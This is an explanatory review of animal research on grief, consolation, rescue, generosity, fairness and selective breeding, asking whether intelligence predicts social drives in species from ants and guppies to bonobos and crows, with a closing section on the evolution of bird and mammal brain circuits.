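In wild baboons, 22 females that lost a close relative had higher stress hormone levels in the following month, unlike females that had not lost one. The bereaved females then groomed an average of 3.8 partners instead of 1.9. They had to seek these partners out, because other baboons did not come to comfort them.

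Not every test finds signs of grief. In one study of rhesus macaques, 11 mothers whose infants had died did not differ significantly from 11 mothers without infants in feeding, grooming or signs of stress. The bereaved mothers tended to rest less, although the researchers had expected them to rest more. Most of the dead infants had been only days old, so their mothers' bond with them may still have been weak.

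Dashti and Goncalves say that researchers have not established whether any other species understands death as permanent. Little is known, too, about which animals console the bereaved or how they recognize that a companion is grieving. The only case of consolation documented under controlled observation comes from a group of 15 adult chimpanzees at a Dutch zoo. After one female had a stillborn infant, the friendly contact she received more than tripled from one month to the next, though most of the group behaved much as before. She did not ask for this contact, and a female who had had a stillbirth years earlier was among those who increased it most. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single death in one group.

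### Rescue in ants

Ants help one another in ways that would look like sympathy in a mammal. *Observation of rescue behaviour in wild boar (Sus scrofa)* (2021) describes ants that rescue members of their colony from a nylon snare buried in sand. Williams reports that some ants rescue others after raids on termite nests and then tend the wounds of the injured.

Pheromones, chemical signals between members of a species, control this care. An ant that responds to the right chemical can save a nestmate without recognising that the other ant is in trouble, let alone feeling sorry for it. Selection can favour such a response because nestmates are usually close relatives.

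Ants' rescue behaviour can be explained without sympathy or high intelligence, though no one can prove that ants feel nothing. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a 2021 review of rescue in ants, notes that rats in the trapped-rat experiment dug at and bit the tube much as rescuing ants do. Similar behaviour can have different causes, so the resemblance does not show that rats lack sympathy, but it does mean that rescue alone is poor evidence of what the rescuer wants.

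The rats took days to learn how to open the door and settled on one way of doing it, which shows some flexibility that a fixed response would not explain. This is evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that they acted from sympathy, because an animal can learn to satisfy a selfish drive just as well.

### Intelligence, bonds or parental care

Intelligence by itself explains these differences poorly. Voles console their companions, while the primatologists Cheney and Seyfarth never saw monkeys console the bereaved, though some macaques do console others after fights. According to Williams, even zebrafish tend to stay near an injured fish, which reduces its distress.

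Intelligence may matter more for the kind of help an animal can give than for how concerned it is. Newen and colleagues predict that rats will respond less appropriately than humans in complicated situations, because rats are poor at taking another's perspective.

Social bonds are a better predictor. About 30% of male prairie voles that live with a female do not form a preference for her, and these males, unlike bonded ones, do not search for her scent after a separation. Among pet dogs, the quality of the relationship predicted how the surviving dog changed after a companion's death better than how long the two had lived together, although this evidence comes from owners' reports.

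Pigtail macaque infants, whose mothers restrict their contact with others, become severely depressed when their mothers are removed. Bonnet macaque infants grow up with several other females who can care for them, and rarely react this way. But when researchers reduced a bonnet infant's social network, it became depressed too. A difference in intelligence seems unlikely to explain this.

These responses may have evolved from parental care. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues argue that concern for others evolved because mothers had to respond to the needs of their young. Once a species has such a response, selection can extend it to mates and companions. Dashti and Goncalves make a similar argument about grief, since bonds between mates involve many of the same hormones, including oxytocin, as bonds between mother and infant.

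Parental care could explain why an animal is able to respond to another's distress, and bonds could explain whose distress it responds to, so the two explanations are compatible. They are hard to separate in mammals and birds because most species that form bonds as adults also look after their young.

Animals that form bonds or care for their young, but not both, would be more informative. If parental care is enough to make an animal respond to another's distress, a solitary animal that raises its young, such as a bear, should sometimes respond to a distressed bear that is neither its cub nor its companion. Some reptiles and fish form pairs, and any that do so without caring for their young could be used to test whether bonds are enough. To measure the effect of intelligence, researchers would need to compare species that have similar bonds and parental care but differ in intelligence, using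 the same test of distress and accounting for shared ancestry.

Octopuses would be a useful test of whether intelligence alone can produce concern for others. If one regularly released a trapped octopus that it had no interest in eating or mating with, that would be surprising evidence that intelligence alone can do so.

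## Experiments on giving and fairness in primates, crows and parrots

An animal that frees a trapped companion may only be trying to end its own discomfort. In experiments on giving, no animal is in distress, and one can provide food for others without getting any itself. Researchers have used much the same test on monkeys, apes, children, crows and parrots, so they can ask whether more intelligent species are also more generous.

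### The group service test

In the group service test, a social group sees a treat on a board outside its cage. An animal can pull a handle to bring the board within reach, but it can't reach the treat while holding the handle, and the board slides back when the animal lets go. Another member of the group can take the treat only while the first animal holds the handle.

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave this test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. The animals first learned to pull the board for food they could reach themselves. They then had five sessions of 70 trials in which only others could benefit. These alternated with sessions in which the bowl was empty, because an animal that pulled just as often for an empty bowl was probably playing.

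Groups that kept giving also had sessions in which a mesh blocked access to the food. An animal that just couldn't resist pulling visible food closer would continue, but one that pulled to feed others should gradually stop.

A group's score is the percentage of treats delivered in the last two test sessions, counting only deliveries by animals that pulled significantly more when there was food to give. Because the score measures unprompted giving, a low score does not show indifference to others. Great apes sometimes help when a companion signals that it needs something.

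### Shared care of the young in primates

Burkart and colleagues compared several possible explanations for why some species give more than others: brain size (their stand-in for cognitive ability), tolerance around food, cooperative hunting, strong social bonds, and how much care infants receive from individuals other than their mothers. This shared care was by far the best predictor. On a standard score that weighs a model's fit against its complexity, the brain-size model did worse than the shared-care model by 19.9 points among non-human primates, and by 29.3 when the children were included. A gap of 10 is usually enough to dismiss the weaker model. Among the non-human species, larger brains were weakly linked with less giving, but the link was no longer significant once the model included shared care.

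Marmosets and tamarins, which have small brains, gave readily. They are cooperative breeders, meaning that individuals other than the parents help raise the young. A helper that looked for chances to feed infants would be more useful than one that fed them only when they begged, so selection could favour a tendency to offer food. Captive marmosets may share up to 80% of the food they obtain in sharing tests, according to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, and an adult with food often calls the young over to take it.

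Humans also share childcare. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that after early infancy, people other than the mother provide about half of a child's care, averaged across many cultures, whereas in other apes the mother provides almost all of it. The children in Burkart and colleagues' study gave about as much as expected from the pattern in other primates.

Marmosets and tamarins all belong to one family, which weakens this evidence. Apart from humans, they were the only cooperative breeders in the sample, so the comparison includes at most two separate origins of cooperative breeding. Some other trait of this family could explain its generosity. Birds provide a better test because cooperative breeding has evolved in many of their lineages.

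### Crows and their relatives

Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, replaced the handle with a perch on a seesaw. A bird that landed on the perch tipped food within reach of the others, and had to stay there until one of them took it. Two groups of magpies delivered 98% and 96% of the food in the last two sessions. In all but four of these deliveries, no bird was waiting at the food when the provider landed, so the magpies were not just responding to begging. In a later retest, they landed in more than 90% of trials with food on the board, but in only 12% and 20% of trials without food.

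A larger team then tested 72 birds from eight species of corvid, the crow family. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, report these scores, with a separate figure for each group:

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nesting | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonial | 98%, 64% |
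| Carrion crow | Yes | Territorial | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonial | 33% |
| Rook | No | Colonial | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Assumed not | Territorial | 70%, 0% |
| Common raven | No | Territorial | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territorial | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | Territorial | 0%, 0% |

The second magpie group scores 64% here instead of 96% because the table leaves out birds that did not clearly distinguish the test from the controls.

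Females from cooperatively breeding species gave more often, measured by landings on the perch, than other females, and males from colonially nesting species gave more often than other males. The result for males held whichever species the team left out of the analysis, but the result for females held in only two of eight such checks. Since only two of the species breed cooperatively as well, the crows give fairly weak support to the explanation from primates.

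Some of the exceptions may be due to how the experiments were done. Only three of the twelve rooks got used to the apparatus. The Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild. The group of New Caledonian crows that scored 70% had three members, and a juvenile provided nearly all of the food. The group that scored zero had only two members.

Intelligence does not seem to explain the pattern. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that the territorial species, which include ravens and New Caledonian crows, are less intelligent than the others. They suggest that males in crowded colonies might give food to advertise their quality, and that females might give it to keep helpers in the group. The birds need not have either aim in mind and may just like feeding others.

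### Parrots

In a 2020 experiment by Brucks and von Bayern, one African grey parrot had ten tokens but could not trade them, while its neighbour could trade tokens for food but had none. Greys passed tokens to their neighbours for no immediate reward. The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need* reports that when the birds then swapped roles, those that had received more help gave more in return. Blue-headed macaws did not help in this way.

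The group service test produced the opposite ranking. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, tested one captive group from each of four parrot species. The macaws delivered 94.3% of the food and the greys only 25%. Eclectus parrots delivered 98% and galahs, a kind of cockatoo, 78.3%.

The greys landed on the perch in every trial, but often no other bird took the food, perhaps because some birds kept others away from it. When the team repeated the test weeks later, the greys delivered food in 82.5% of trials and the galahs in 46.7%. If the ranking of the same two groups can reverse within weeks, a single score is weak evidence about their species.

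The parrots also add little to the case for cooperative breeding. The eclectus is the only one of the four species that breeds cooperatively, but the group had only five members and the effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Two eclectus parrots and two galahs also learned to step on the perch repeatedly in the control sessions to get more quickly to the next trial that rewarded them. Nesting had the opposite effect from the one in crows, as males from territorial species landed more often. In all four species, birds gave more to those they were friendlier with, which may help explain the macaws' generosity.

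For comparison, Brucks and colleagues cite scores in the same test of 2% for bonobos, 3.1% for capuchin monkeys and 60.9% for marmosets. Intelligence does not easily explain why marmosets are so much more generous than bonobos. Breeding systems explain giving better, although the evidence is reasonably strong only in primates. If breeding systems are the reason, generosity is a product of a particular kind of selection, and an intelligent species without that history might have very little of it.

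However, the test is designed to be easy enough for small-brained animals to understand, so it can't show whether intelligence matters when a giver has to work out what someone else needs. Burkart and colleagues also suggest that generosity contributed to human intelligence. They propose that our ancestors already had the abilities of a great ape when they began to share childcare, and that a new motive to help led them to use those abilities for teaching, language and joint work. This would explain why marmosets, which have the motive but not an ape's brain, did not develop in the same way. But the proposed change happened only once, so comparisons between species can't test the explanation.

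### Cucumbers and grapes

A sense of fairness, unlike generosity, requires an animal to compare what it gets with what others get. Researchers have mostly studied one part of fairness, inequity aversion, which is a negative response to an unequal division. In every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give up a reward rather than accept less than another child.

Brosnan and de Waal reported something similar in capuchins in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). Two females took turns handing a pebble back to an experimenter in return for food. When both got cucumber, they completed 95% of the exchanges. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the one still getting cucumber completed only 60%, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*. Some monkeys threw the cucumber away. The monkeys refused even more often if their partner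 got a grape without working for it (Emory University, 2003).

However, the capuchins also refused more often when the experimenter put a grape in an empty adjacent compartment. A monkey might therefore reject cucumber because it has just seen a grape and hoped to get it, regardless of whether another monkey receives it (the disappointment hypothesis). In another version of this hypothesis, the animal is disappointed in the experimenter for not giving it something better when they could have.

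Later experiments found signs of inequity aversion in chimpanzees, crows, ravens and other animals, but many attempts to repeat the results failed. In *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* (2019), Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues tested African greys, blue-headed macaws and two larger macaw species. The greys and blue-headed macaws did not trade less when a partner got better food. Great green macaws did trade less, but they traded about as little when the better food went into an empty compartment.

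Von Bayern has suggested that parrots tolerate unequal rewards because they pair for life. In the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food*, she explains that two birds that depend on each other so heavily lose little if one occasionally does better. If so, the same bond could make a parrot both generous and indifferent to fairness.

### How the pooled analysis separated envy from disappointment

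Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, the animal could accept or reject what it was offered. In simplified notation, their model was

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βx + u

Here p is the probability that an animal refuses in a given trial, and x is 1 if the trial has the feature of interest and 0 otherwise. The term u allows species, studies and individuals to differ both in how often they refuse and in how strongly they respond to x. The odds of refusal are e<sup>β</sup> times as high when the feature is present, so an e<sup>β</sup> of 1 means no effect.

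| What x marks | Odds of refusal multiplied by | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner gets a better deal | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 | 0.09 |
| A better reward is on show, whoever gets it | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 | 0.03 |
| A partner gets a better deal, counting only trials with a better reward on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 | 0.99 |

The most informative comparison is between trials in which the partner gets the grape and trials in which the experimenter only displays it. If animals objected to a partner's better treatment, they should refuse more often when the partner gets the grape. Across the 17 studies that allowed this comparison, they did not. Human adults and children given equivalent tests respond to the partner's treatment as well as to disappointment.

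Ritov and colleagues preregistered only the first comparison. The interval for the last one also includes a moderate effect, and averaging over 18 species could hide a real effect in one of them. When they analyzed chimpanzees and capuchins separately, they found no significant effect of inequity, but also none of disappointment.

The analysis covers only one kind of task, leaving out experiments in which animals work together for food or choose between ways of dividing it. It includes only trials that offered the animal some reward, which excludes the best evidence from dogs. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reports that dogs do not object to getting worse food than a partner but do respond badly to getting nothing. The analysis also missed seven eligible studies, although only one of them had reported inequity aversion.

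### Replies from bonobos and capuchins

The most direct challenge since then is *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested six bonobos and combined the results with earlier data, for a total of nine animals. Both foods were visible in every trial, so the sight of a grape alone could not explain a difference. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were still about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better.

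Moving a grape towards a partner might still raise expectations that putting one in a bucket does not. Another experiment therefore had either a person or a machine deliver the better food, either to a partner or to an empty room. In an earlier version, chimpanzees had refused more when a person was in charge, whether or not a partner was there, which suggested that they were disappointed in the person. The bonobos refused most when a machine delivered the better food to a partner.

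That result fits inequity aversion. But the bonobos showed no similar increase when a person favoured the partner, although they had objected to this in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. Only three bonobos took part in the machine version. I would treat this as a reason to test more bonobos rather than a demonstration that they care about fairness.

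Experiments on capuchins have not settled the matter either. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 study, notes that capuchins have consistently returned favours in food-sharing experiments, while results on inequity aversion vary with apparently minor details of the set-up. Before the pooled analysis appeared, Brosnan held in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (2023) that some other species respond badly when a partner does better. This may prove true of some species in some settings, but no other species has been shown to have a sense of fairness like that of humans.

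### What a sense of fairness would require

Intelligence could matter more for fairness than for giving. Ritov and colleagues point out that to object to unequal rewards, an animal would have to keep track of how the experimenter treats it and another animal, compare the treatment, and recognise that the experimenter could have treated them equally. Some species may lack the memory or reasoning for this. But chimpanzees seem able to compare alternative possibilities, so they may lack the motive instead. If so, a sense of fairness requires intelligence, but intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

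Humans may have acquired the fairness motive because they depended on cooperation with many different partners and had to divide what they produced together. Other cooperative animals can divide things by rank. *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups* (Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann, 2025) proposes that fairness grew out of older expectations that individuals have of particular partners. An animal could resent poor treatment by a friend without any idea that everyone should get the same.

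## Selective breeding and close relatives: separating temperament from intelligence

Selective breeding is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the link between intelligence and drives. Comparing parrots, crows and apes can't isolate that link because they differ in so many ways. A breeder starts with one population, chooses parents for a single trait, such as speed in a maze, and keeps conditions the same for all the animals. If fear or sociability also changes over the generations, something connects it to the chosen trait.

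Closely related species allow a rougher version of the same comparison. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, inherited similar brains from a recent common ancestor but differ in temperament.

### How selection on one trait moves another

Suppose a breeder selects on trait X and also measures trait Y. According to the standard theory of inherited traits, their averages change in one generation by

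ΔX = S V<sub>A</sub> / V<sub>P</sub>

ΔY = S C<sub>A</sub> / V<sub>P</sub>

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average in X. V<sub>P</sub> is the total variance of X among the animals, and V<sub>A</sub> is the part of it that parents pass on. C<sub>A</sub> is the inherited covariance of X and Y, which is positive if genes that raise X also tend to raise Y.

Suppose X is a mouse's speed at solving a puzzle and Y is how often it freezes in fear. If C<sub>A</sub> is zero, breeding faster solvers leaves freezing unchanged, apart from chance. If C<sub>A</sub> is negative, freezing becomes rarer. Because C<sub>A</sub> is the same whichever trait the breeder selects, breeding mice that freeze less should then also produce faster solvers.

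Each generation has few parents, so a gene can spread by chance. The best experiments therefore breed several separate lines in each direction.

A real link can still be hard to interpret. The same genes might affect both reasoning and fear, or the puzzle might partly measure fear, because a frightened mouse may stay still even if it knows what to do.

### Tryon's rats

From the 1920s to the 1940s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred two lines of rats, one from rats that made few errors in a maze and the other from rats that made many. After seven generations, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview on the website gwern.net. Tryon also had mothers from each line raise pups from the other, to check that upbringing was not responsible for the difference.

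Rosenthal and Fode (1963) told students that some ordinary rats were bright and others dull, and the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. This seemed to cast doubt on earlier results like Tryon's. According to the overview, however, the effect was far smaller than the difference between Tryon's lines, and his maze was automated, so handlers had little chance to influence the scores.

The difference between the lines was real, but not simply one of intelligence. In 1949, Searle gave both lines a range of tests and found that they differed in motivation and fearfulness as well as learning. Bright rats were keener on food, and dull rats were more afraid of mechanical parts of the apparatus. Both differences would have helped the bright line in a mechanised maze with food at the end.

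In *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, Markowitz and Becker (1969) found the opposite ranking. Their rats had to choose between a light and a dark compartment, and the correct choice later switched. The dull line learned faster and made fewer errors, whether the rats were working for food or avoiding shocks. With food, the two lines' scores did not overlap. The lines did equally well on a simple problem in which the correct side was always left or always right until the experimenters reversed it. After about 60,000 trials with 100 rats, Markowitz and Becker recommended dropping the labels "bright" and "dull".

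Tryon had therefore bred rats with skills and motives that suited one maze. *Rodent strain differences in sensory function and gating* describes similar reversals between other strains and recommends combining several kinds of test.

Upbringing can also hide an inherited difference. The Animal Welfare Institute summarises an experiment by Cooper and Zubek (1958) with bright and dull rats. In cages full of objects to explore, the dull rats caught up with the bright ones. In restricted surroundings, the bright rats fell to the level of the dull ones.

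### Mice that solve puzzles

Perepelkina and Poletaeva (2022), in *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution*, tried to select for an ability closer to reasoning. They put each mouse in a brightly lit box with an underpass to a dark compartment, which mice prefer. The underpass was open at first, but in later stages a plug blocked it, and the mouse had to realise the passage was still there and remove the plug.

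Parents for the "plus" line had to solve both plug stages within 60 to 90 seconds, while parents for the "minus" line had to fail both when given four minutes for each. Between the first and fifth generations, the share of mice that could solve the first plug stage rose in the plus line and fell in the minus line.

Fear changed too. The researchers put hungry mice in an unfamiliar arena with cheese, a food they had never eaten. Plus mice generally ate more of it. In the fifth generation they froze about 1.5 times on average, compared with 6.7 for minus mice and 5.2 for unselected mice. Plus mice were also quicker to enter the dark compartment when the underpass was open and there was no puzzle to solve.

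Many of the minus mice that failed had pawed or bitten at the plug, so they seemed to know where the passage was. Perepelkina and Poletaeva suggest that the lines differ in their ability to carry out a solution, and perhaps in their persistence. If so, five generations of selection for reasoning mainly changed something other than reasoning. The study had only one line in each direction, so chance may also explain some of the change in fear.

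### Guppies with larger brains

Breeding for brain size avoids part of this problem, because a calm fish gains no advantage when breeders select only for brain size. In the experiment described in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, researchers let pairs of guppies breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. Offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body size founded the next generation of three large-brained lines, and offspring of the pairs with the smallest founded that of three small-brained lines.

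After only two generations of selective breeding, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. Large-brained females did better on a learning task. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that larger brains were the reason, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later test on males, reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, supports that interpretation. Males from the large-brained lines had brains 13.8% heavier than those of small-brained males. When males swam through a maze to reach a female every day for two weeks, the large-brained ones improved faster.

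The larger brains also had drawbacks, as the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better among predators than small-brained females, but large-brained males had no such advantage.

Temperament also changed. In 2014 the same team reported that large-brained guppies explored an open tank more and released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined. But they were slower to eat from a new food source, so they were not bolder in every way. A later experiment found no effect of brain size on how closely unfamiliar guppies kept together. In these fish, brain size seems genetically linked to stress and exploration, but not obviously to shoaling.

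### Rats and foxes bred for temperament

Other breeders selected on temperament and looked for changes in learning. The Maudsley rats were bred in two lines, one for high and one for low fearfulness in an open arena. *Avoidance learning and failure to learn in two strains of rats* cites several experiments in which the fearful line was worse at learning to avoid a shock. The psychologists Broadhurst and Levine, who ran two of these experiments, suggested that fear inhibits the movement the task requires. A frightened rat may therefore freeze even if it understands the warning.

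The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. He began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms (*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*). In each generation, only the foxes that were friendly towards a person, for instance whining and wagging their tails, could breed, which was about 5% of males and 20% of females. Over the decades, the foxes' cortisol levels fell sharply and their stress glands became less reactive (*Being a Dog*, a review of domestication).

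Hare and colleagues (2005) tested whether selection for tameness had changed the foxes' social intelligence. They hid food and pointed to where it was. Kits from the tame population, which had not been selected for this skill, used such gestures as well as dog puppies did and better than kits from a population not bred for tameness.

Selection for a friendly temperament may have improved social intelligence as a by-product. Or ordinary foxes may have the same ability but be too wary of people, or too uninterested in them, to use it. A test with a human hand can't easily distinguish between these explanations, and the second needs fewer changes in the brain.

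Tame foxes are famous for floppy ears and curly tails, which many biologists saw as part of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that supposedly comes with tameness in many species. Lord and colleagues (2020) criticised this account, pointing out that the experiment's founding foxes were already farm animals and that some of these traits were present before it began. *Fear and Foxes* traces part of the founders' ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had kept foxes that had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity.

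*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reviews the dispute that followed. Lord and colleagues also argued that the breeders had started with a few unusually friendly foxes, whose other traits could have spread by chance. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding parts of the syndrome in the founders can't show that the syndrome doesn't exist. The breeders also occasionally brought in foxes from other farms, which should have limited the effects of chance. But *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals have only some of the supposed traits.

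Most of this criticism concerns ears, tails and coats. It doesn't undermine the evidence that selection made the foxes tamer, although the experiment started with animals that were already partly tame. It is more relevant to the gesture test, which compared only one tame population with one control population, so something other than selection for tameness could have caused the difference.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

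Chimpanzees and bonobos separated only one to two million years ago. In the wild, chimpanzees use many tools to get at hidden food, while bonobos use few. Bonobos are shyer around new things and more tolerant of others while feeding. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) gave 106 chimpanzees and 34 bonobos in African sanctuaries the same 16 tasks, grouped into six scales. The table gives the average proportion of correct responses.

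| Scale | Chimpanzee females, males | Bonobo females, males | Clear species difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.67 | No |
| Quantities | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.64, 0.66 | No |
| Tools and causality | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.57, 0.48 | Chimpanzees better |
| Social learning | 0.16, 0.10 | 0.13, 0.05 | No |
| Communication | 0.58, 0.56 | 0.59, 0.46 | No |
| Theory of mind | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.51, 0.54 | Bonobos better |

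The theory-of-mind scale measured how well the apes followed a person's gaze and worked out what a person was trying to do. Both differences between the species remained when Herrmann and colleagues compared the bonobos with 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex.

Chimpanzees and bonobos look about equally intelligent overall, with different strengths that match how they live. Those strengths may partly reflect what interests each species. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* notes that some captive bonobos have equalled or surpassed chimpanzees at using tools. Bonobos also make more eye contact than chimpanzees, which could help them follow a gaze even if they don't understand other minds any better.

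Chimpanzees and bonobos differ much more in violence than in test scores. Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, some inferred or suspected rather than seen, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Most of the chimpanzees' victims belonged to other communities. Chimpanzees also kill infants and sometimes gang up to kill members of their own group. Bonobo groups usually meet peacefully, although *Unpeeling the layers of language* mentions anecdotal reports of attempted infanticide by both male and female bonobos.

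Everyday aggression doesn't fit this contrast. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, describe two conflicting studies of wild males. Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were aggressive about three times as often as 15 male chimpanzees at Gombe. The difference remained when they counted only contact aggression. The other study compared bonobos at Wamba with chimpanzees at Kalinzu and found more contact aggression among the chimpanzees.

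Bryon and colleagues then compared 189 chimpanzees and bonobos in 22 zoo groups. They recorded 3,243 acts of aggression and found no overall difference between the species, but the species differed in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos also attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. Groups of the same species varied a great deal. Zoo groups don't meet hostile neighbours, so this study has no bearing on the killings between communities.

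Bonobos quarrel often, so they are not simply a peaceful version of the chimpanzee, but their quarrels rarely end in death. One common explanation is that food is more evenly spread in bonobo forests, so females can stay together and support one another against males. Whatever the cause, chimpanzees and bonobos have similar intelligence but differ greatly in how often they kill, so ape-level intelligence evidently neither prevents lethal violence nor makes it inevitable.

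### Tolerant and despotic macaques

The macaque comparison mentioned earlier had a similar outcome, with a larger difference in boldness. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested 60 male rhesus macaques and 40 male Barbary macaques, a more tolerant species. The two species have similar brains and live in groups of similar size and structure.

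In one task, a person looked up, and the researchers recorded whether the monkey looked up too. In another, the person watched a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes and then reached into either that box or the empty one. Monkeys of both species looked longer when the person reached into the wrong box, as if they had expected the person to know where the fruit was. A third task also used looking time, to test whether monkeys expected a person to keep reaching for the same object after it had moved. The evidence for this expectation was weaker and appeared only when the researchers combined the data from both species.

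Rhesus and Barbary macaques responded similarly in all three tasks. Rhesus macaques were much bolder, with 40.7% approaching a strange toy compared with 7.5% of Barbary macaques. Bolder individuals did no better or worse on the social tasks.

The tolerant species, Barbary macaques, may have a small advantage. Among the monkeys that completed everything, 12 of 34 Barbary macaques and 7 of 59 rhesus macaques passed all three tasks. But any score above zero counted as a pass, and a monkey could easily get one by chance. The two species did not differ on a combined score.

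The tests may explain why boldness mattered much less in these monkeys than in mice. The monkeys only had to look, whereas the mice had to move a plug and the Maudsley rats had to act before a shock. Fear is more likely to lower an animal's score when the animal has to act.

### How far temperament and ability can vary separately

Comparisons of close relatives suggest that temperament can change a good deal while intelligence stays much the same. The breeding experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since selection on ability, brain size or tameness often changed other traits too. Part of this effect is probably an artefact of tests that reward calm or hungry animals. The guppy results are harder to explain this way because the breeders never selected on behaviour, so some of the link between brains and temperament is likely to be genetic.

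However, two traits can be genetically correlated without one requiring the other. Unless the correlation is perfect, some animals will have genes that raise one trait without changing the other, and a breeder can choose those animals as parents. For example, one could breed mice that solve the plug puzzle quickly but are as fearful as ordinary mice. If ability stopped improving whenever the breeder held fear constant, over many generations and on several kinds of test, that would be much stronger evidence that improving ability requires changing fear. None of these experiments included such a test.

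It is also sometimes unclear whether a trait belongs to temperament or intelligence. *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive* links tolerance to self-control, which some researchers count as a cognitive ability and others as part of temperament. A correlation between intelligence and self-control may therefore result partly from how the two are defined.

As a test of the orthogonality thesis, these experiments are limited mainly by the narrow range of goals they covered. Belyaev's foxes became less afraid of people and friendlier to them, and Tryon's bright rats became keener on food, but ordinary foxes and rats already have drives of this kind. The experiments changed the strength of these drives over a few generations, or a few dozen for the foxes, but did not produce an animal with a final goal unlike anything its ancestors wanted.

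## Evidence from brains and molecules: shared inheritance or separate evolution

Selective breeding can change the strength of a drive, but it can't show where the drive came from. Crows and apes both form lasting bonds and console distressed companions. If these habits evolved separately, that would suggest that intelligent social animals tend to develop them. But the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, about 320 million years ago, may already have had the mechanisms behind these habits, and both lineages may have kept them. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so biologists also compare how brains develop, which genes their cells use and which hormones affect them.

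### How birds and mammals build similar circuits

The pallium is the region of the brain where the neocortex forms in mammals. Birds have no neocortex, but their pallium handles sensory information with a similar circuit. One kind of neuron receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. It passes them to a second kind, which combines them, and a third kind sends the result out of the pallium. Reptiles have similar circuits, so some biologists concluded that all three groups inherited them from a common ancestor.

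Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles). They gave chick, gecko and mouse embryos a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked neurons ended up. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should form in the same order and from the same part of the embryo in each species.

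The chick and mouse circuits differed in both respects. In one of the two bird circuits studied, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them and the neurons that combine signals form last. The mouse circuit grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium, and this bird circuit grows from the lower part, which in mammals mostly produces areas for smell and part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear. In a mouse, a single stem cell can produce every kind of neuron in the circuit, but a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places.

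The same method can detect inheritance. Members of the team had earlier used it on the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and found that its neurons form in much the same order across several species.

Two companion studies compared the cells themselves. In one, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) catalogued the genes active in cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, with mice and reptiles. Most types of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged, except in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

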